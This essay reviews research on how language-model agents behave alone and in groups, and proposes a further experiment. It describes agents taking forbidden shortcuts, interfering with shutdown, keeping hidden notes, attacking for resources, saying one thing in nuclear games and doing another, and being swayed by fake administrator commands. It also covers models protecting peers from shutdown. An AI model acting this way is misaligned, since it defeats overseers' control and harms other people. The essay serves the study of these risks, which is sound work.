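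There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses these figures to estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

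They now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Only three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave this much acceleration less than a 4% chance. Such a large shift is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about precise dates from a revised version of the same model.

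How this speedup would affect the balance between AIs depends on who speeds up. If only the leader worked at 1.7 times the old pace, it would make 20.4 months' worth of progress in a year while its rivals made 12, adding 8.4 months to its lead. If everyone sped up equally, a three-month gap would shrink to about 1.8 months because rivals would make the same progress sooner, but the difference in capability would stay the same. An AI that measured the gap in months might then wrongly conclude that its rivals were catching up.

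METR's estimate covers one company, so we can't use it to work out which of these is happening. Lifland and colleagues also think that if an American company trained an AI able to replace its researchers soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A thief with enough computing power could then wipe out most of a lead within weeks. An AI that expected this would have reason to act before the theft or put much of its effort into preventing it.

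## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

Researchers have begun to test how AIs treat each other by letting language models act as agents. In these experiments, each model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and sees the result before choosing again. Nothing real is at stake, but researchers can see whether the agents grab resources, attack a neighbour or keep an agreement. They can also change one detail and rerun the situation, which nobody can do with wars between states.

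### Agents acting alone

To tell what rivals change, we need to know how AIs behave without them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, with each model working alone. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent whose cloud budget was running out could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts let an agent interfere with a planned shutdown or keep hidden notes for its later sessions.

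The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. They judged the agents mainly by what had changed on the computer, not by the agents' explanations. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The rate depended heavily on the situation:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
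|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut and it is useful | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut but it is useless | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

Agents rarely took shortcuts that didn't help, which is some evidence that they took shortcuts because they were useful. They were also far more likely to break a rule when nothing else worked. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In most of the 86 cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

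Rivals could lead AI agents to misbehave even if the agents didn't fear them. The agents in this experiment misbehaved most when an honest route was blocked, and a competitor could block one by buying the last available computing time. This remains a guess, because the experiment contained no other agents. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy.

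### Two agents and no food

Sugarscape is a classic computer simulation in which simple agents roam a grid and collect food. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a similar world. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

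When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to. In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food. The researchers then repeated this test with one added sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attacks after the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
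| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The drop is equally consistent with GPT-4o continuing whatever kind of story the prompt seemed to start, since desperate struggles for food are common in stories.

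The samples also appear small. The results are consistent with six trials per model and prompt, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. With six attacks in twelve trials, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. Although the paper links aggression to larger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure, then put lethal poison in the way. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the poison every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also killed for energy in half of the earlier trials, and a single drive to survive can't easily explain both results.

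The agents that turned back may have been reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot. An agent that expects to die on the way can't deliver the treasure, so staying alive would be an instrumental goal for it. The test can't distinguish this reasoning from an instinct to survive.

### Twenty-five agents in three factories

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger simulation called CIVA. In the main experiments, 25 copies of GPT-4o live in a town with three factories. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources and needs about 1 unit a day to stay alive. An agent can work, explore, do nothing, or spend resources to bring a new resident into the town. It can also send messages, give resources away, attack another agent, or propose that its factory absorb another.

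The rules determine how attractive aggression is. If the attacker has a units and the target has b, the attack succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

An attacker therefore has a 50% chance against an equal and a 73% chance against an agent with one unit less. If it wins, the target dies and the attacker takes everything the target had. If it fails, it loses nothing, so an AI should attack at any odds unless it risks retaliation or the loss of the target's help. The agents' memories cover only the last three days, so a bad reputation may not last long.

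These conditions favour aggression much more than most real ones would. Even so, when the researchers did not alter the agents' values, about 90% of the acts classed as cooperation or betrayal were cooperative.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5, read the records and label what the agents did. Three of its labels matter most here:

- Power-seeking means acting mainly to gain control, influence or surplus resources beyond what the agent needs for short-term survival.
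- Self-preservation means acting mainly to avoid an imminent harm, such as starvation or the loss of a factory.
- Cooperation means acting or communicating for mutual benefit, for example through gifts, alliances or joint attacks.

Power-seeking in this sense includes ordinary accumulation, so a high rate doesn't mean agents were trying to take over. The labels also depend on motives. A factory merger counts as power-seeking if an agent wants to control wages, but as cooperation if it benefits both sides. The researchers checked 30 labelled excerpts by hand and found no errors, but a human reader may also struggle to tell these motives apart.

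This matters because the town needs mergers. A factory with n workers runs at an efficiency of 1/(1 + e^−0.3(n − 6)), and the three factories together can produce at most 25 units a day. If the factories had equal capacity and the 25 agents spread evenly among them, they would produce only about 17 units, and some agents would eventually starve. A single factory with all the capacity and all the workers would produce almost 25. An agent that pushes for a merger may therefore be both gaining power and saving its neighbours from starvation.

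### Changing the agents' values

Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values by adding a few sentences to their prompts. For example, some agents read that they valued power and control over people and resources, and others that they rejected benevolence and disregarded the needs of others. When every agent rejected benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. When every agent valued power, the population stayed low, the share of cooperative acts fell from about 90% to 70%, and betrayal and deception became more common.

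Valuing power was also associated with more cooperation, though less strongly than with betrayal. An agent that wants to dominate a town still needs allies, and joint attacks count as cooperation.

Rejecting power also left the town less able to survive losing agents. The researchers estimated how many agents the town could lose from its stable size before it tended to die out. The number was about 19 when the agents' values were unaltered, about 11 when half of them rejected power, and about 5 when half rejected benevolence. In one recorded run, agents who rejected power cared so much about equality that they had little incentive to expand, and the town declined. The town's survival seems to have depended on agents having some willingness to gather and invest resources.

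The researchers also varied the share of agents with an altered value from none to all, in steps of 25 percentage points. They report sharp tipping points, where a small increase in that share has a large effect. In the main text, they place the tipping point at about 25% for agents that reject benevolence and about 75% for agents that value power. In an appendix, they place the tipping point for benevolence at about 50% and report that, for power, the population measure approaches zero at about 50%, although the breakpoints often come closer to 75%.

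The experiment tested only five levels, with three runs at each, so it can't locate a tipping point precisely. These runs also started with 15 agents instead of 25. The safer conclusion is that a minority of ruthless agents can sometimes do disproportionate damage to a group, and that how large the minority must be depends on the rules of the simulation.

A town of 100 agents showed the same broad pattern for benevolence, as did a version that used Mistral Medium instead of GPT-4o. The researchers don't report how often agents sought power in towns of different sizes.

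### Repeated dilemmas between different models

CIVA's agents were all copies of one model. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models from competing companies play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against ten simple programs. The payoffs were the same as in the data centre shared by the chess AI and the pi AI. The researchers told the models to maximise their total score.

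Every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round. This works like a discount factor, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory of repeated games predicts. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when doing so was no longer to its advantage, and even cooperated more often.

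The tournaments also included selection. After each of the first four phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weaker ones lost them. The researchers squared the ratio of each strategy's score to the average, so a strategy that scored 10% above average grew by about 21%. When matches were short, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. By the fifth, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other 8 were copies of a program that always starts by defecting.

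Competition can therefore remove a cooperative AI even if nobody sets out to destroy it, as the argument from selection predicts. But the outcome depended on the environment. When another round was 90% likely, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. The researchers ran each of these tournaments only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In a separate tournament, three models from different companies played each other, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a program that moved at random. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. This is encouraging for peace between AIs, but two AI sellers that cooperated this reliably might also keep their prices high at their customers' expense.

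### Simulated nuclear crises

In these dilemmas, a betrayed player can always play the next round. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied a harsher kind of rivalry, in which one side can permanently defeat the other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The chosen action could differ from the announced one.

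| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident turned a severe attack by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

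GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is similar to the behavior of Sotala's desperate AIs, which attack at poor odds because waiting means certain defeat. But deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

The games also illustrate how reputation can mislead. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Opponents that relied on its record at low levels could therefore badly misjudge what it would do when more was at stake, as in the model where a single betrayal can win permanent control.

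These rates are a poor basis for prediction because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so neither side had much to gain from compromise. Some scenarios also encouraged particular arguments. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. But the scenario already included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

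In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in single questions about nuclear policy, and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 8% to 23% of the time. The model that recommended actual nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers.

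Part of this gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about 26% of such games, still far below 64% to 86%. The rest could come from the rival's behaviour, the assigned roles, the scenarios or differences between the models, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

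Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. If a model can answer the same question differently when asked again, a result from 21 games could change noticeably in another 21.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

Studying how AIs choose allies requires a game with at least three players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers compete for territory in Europe, negotiate in private, and can break their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various models each play 20 games as France against six copies of the small model Devstral Small.

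The other powers' attitude to France usually worsened as its army grew. This looks like balancing against the strongest player, but a power in Diplomacy grows by taking territory, so the others may have disliked France for attacking them rather than for being strong. Waltz's theory predicts hostility to strength itself, while Walt's also gives weight to aggressive behaviour. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving France a large army at the start of the game.

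Alliances may also have held back a strong player. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other players even when it had a large army. With negotiation allowed, it beat another strong model, Kimi K2, by only 0.65 points on average, a gap that could easily be chance. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3's lead was 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, alliances between AIs could slow an expansion that nobody could stop by force. But a clear lead without negotiation and an unclear one with it don't prove that negotiation changed the size of the lead.

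AI alliances were also vulnerable to manipulative messages. In another test, one power tried to win over six others that all considered it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A message disguised as an administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods, but changed the others' attitudes more than twice as much. All six were copies of Mistral Small, which had received no advice about such tricks. Other models might resist such messages better, but an AI choosing allies would need to know which ones an outsider could take over this way.

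An alliance in which models protect other models from shutdown would be more worrying for people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues, examines whether this happens. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the study as a stress test of medium realism, because the pressure comes from how the experimenters present the other model.

A model that reliably protected others in such a test might do so for several reasons. It might be acting out a story about loyalty, or applying a general reluctance to cause harm. It might also expect the other model to protect it in return, which would be the beginning of an alliance. Researchers could test for this last motive by varying whether the other model can help in return. An AI looking for allies should protect a useful partner more often than a useless one, while an AI that just dislikes shutdowns should protect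 both.

### Role-play, suggestive prompts and copies

A model in a simulation may attack for what it gains, or because it is playing the part researchers gave it. Role-play is a serious problem in CIVA. Zhang and colleagues say that their agents interact without explicit role-play, but every agent's prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT ACT OUT OF THE CHARACTER". An agent told that it values dominance and must stay in character will probably try to dominate. Such results show what a group of power-seeking agents would do to a community, but they provide little evidence about whether AIs would seek power without such instructions.

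A role can also affect a model's choices without any such order. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models the same scenarios, changing only the country being advised. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The models may have been reproducing what people write about North Korea, or judging that its situation called for different advice.

Listing an action in a prompt can suggest it to the agents. In both survival simulations, the agents read every turn that they could attack others. The wording of the advice also mattered in Diplomacy, where Duffy and colleagues found that Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time with their original prompt and 24% of the time with one that strongly urged attack. With the second prompt, Devstral Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. *Instrumental Choices* is more convincing in this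 respect because its agents had to discover the shortcuts themselves.

The results are still relevant. A company could deploy an AI with a prompt that urges it to beat its competitors by any means, and the harm to victims would be the same even if the AI was only playing a role. But when an experiment's setup creates the conflict, we can't learn from it how often conflict would arise otherwise.

The 25 agents in CIVA were all copies of GPT-4o. They had separate memories and resources, so they could be rivals in the sense that each could seek the same things for itself. But because they shared the same training, one sentence in a prompt could change the behavior of many of them in the same way at once. A tipping point in such a group may partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to that sentence. A population of independently built AIs would probably respond less uniformly.

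Identical training doesn't guarantee that copies of a model will cooperate, even though each can predict the other well. In one of Payne's games, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. In another, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept playing for 40 turns. Each pair played only one game.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

Most of the findings about scarce resources come from old models. GPT-4o was the most aggressive model in the food experiment and the only one in CIVA's main runs. The experiments with repeated dilemmas used weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the same rates may no longer apply.

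Comparing the nuclear games with the earlier dilemmas gives some indirect evidence about what has changed. Payne sees striking parallels between the models' strategic personalities in the two settings, but the parallels seem weaker to me. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when the game was likely to end soon, which is roughly the opposite of what GPT-5.2 did when it faced a deadline. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models in its tournament, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 escalated steadily. The games are very different, so the change may come from the setting rather than the models.

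The best evidence that harmful behaviour persists from older to newer models comes from Gemini. Gemini 2.5 models attacked for energy and exploited cooperative partners, a Gemini 3 model chose full nuclear war, and two Gemini 3 models took most of the shortcuts in the office tasks. But these were different models tested under different conditions, and the GPT models don't show the same persistence, since GPT-4o was aggressive but GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the office tasks. Newer models can also recognise a test more easily. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a model clearly showed it suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

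### An experiment that would isolate rivalry

None of these studies measures how power-seeking changes when only the number of agents, or only their relative strength, varies. CIVA was run at several sizes, but its results by size concern survival, not power-seeking. In Diplomacy, the players' own choices changed their relative strength during play. In the nuclear games, the two sides had unequal forces, but they also had different leaders and stories.

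A better experiment could build on the office tasks. Suppose each agent manages one team's computing budget and has its own work to finish. It can request more computing time, buy it from other teams, or take it without permission. It can also try to gain permanent control over how the office allocates computing time. The instructions describe only the work and the rules, so the agents have to discover these options themselves.

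To test the effect of the number of rivals, researchers would compare eight-team offices in which one, two, four or all eight teams have an AI manager. A simple program would run the remaining teams on a fixed schedule. Every office would then have the same resources and needs, so adding rivals would increase the number of other teams that can compete, bargain or retaliate, but wouldn't make computing time scarcer.

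To test the effect of relative strength, they would keep four AI managers and a total of 100 units of computing power, and randomly choose one manager to receive 25, 40, 55 or 85 units. The others would divide the rest equally. With 40 units, the chosen manager would be the strongest but weaker than the other three combined. With 55, it would be stronger than the other three combined. If coalitions restrain AIs, attempts to gain permanent control should become more common somewhere between 40 and 55 units.

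The researchers would need separate measures for the three meanings of power-seeking. They could find out how much an agent values power by offering it spare capacity in return for slower progress on its work. They would count attempts to gain permanent control, and record what share of the agents' total effort went into gaining or guarding resources. They would also have to report takeover attempts both per agent and per office. If each agent had an independent 2% chance of trying, an office of eight would see at least one attempt about 15% of the time, even if rivals had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

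Half of the offices could use copies of one model, and the other half could use models from different companies, to test whether copies behave like real rivals. Some agents should also be able to reach their goals with what they already have, because the threat of a rival might lead even these agents to seek more.

Such an experiment would need many runs because misbehaviour is rare. Researchers would need about 1,140 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in its rate from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level. The CIVA project had 312 runs across all its variations.
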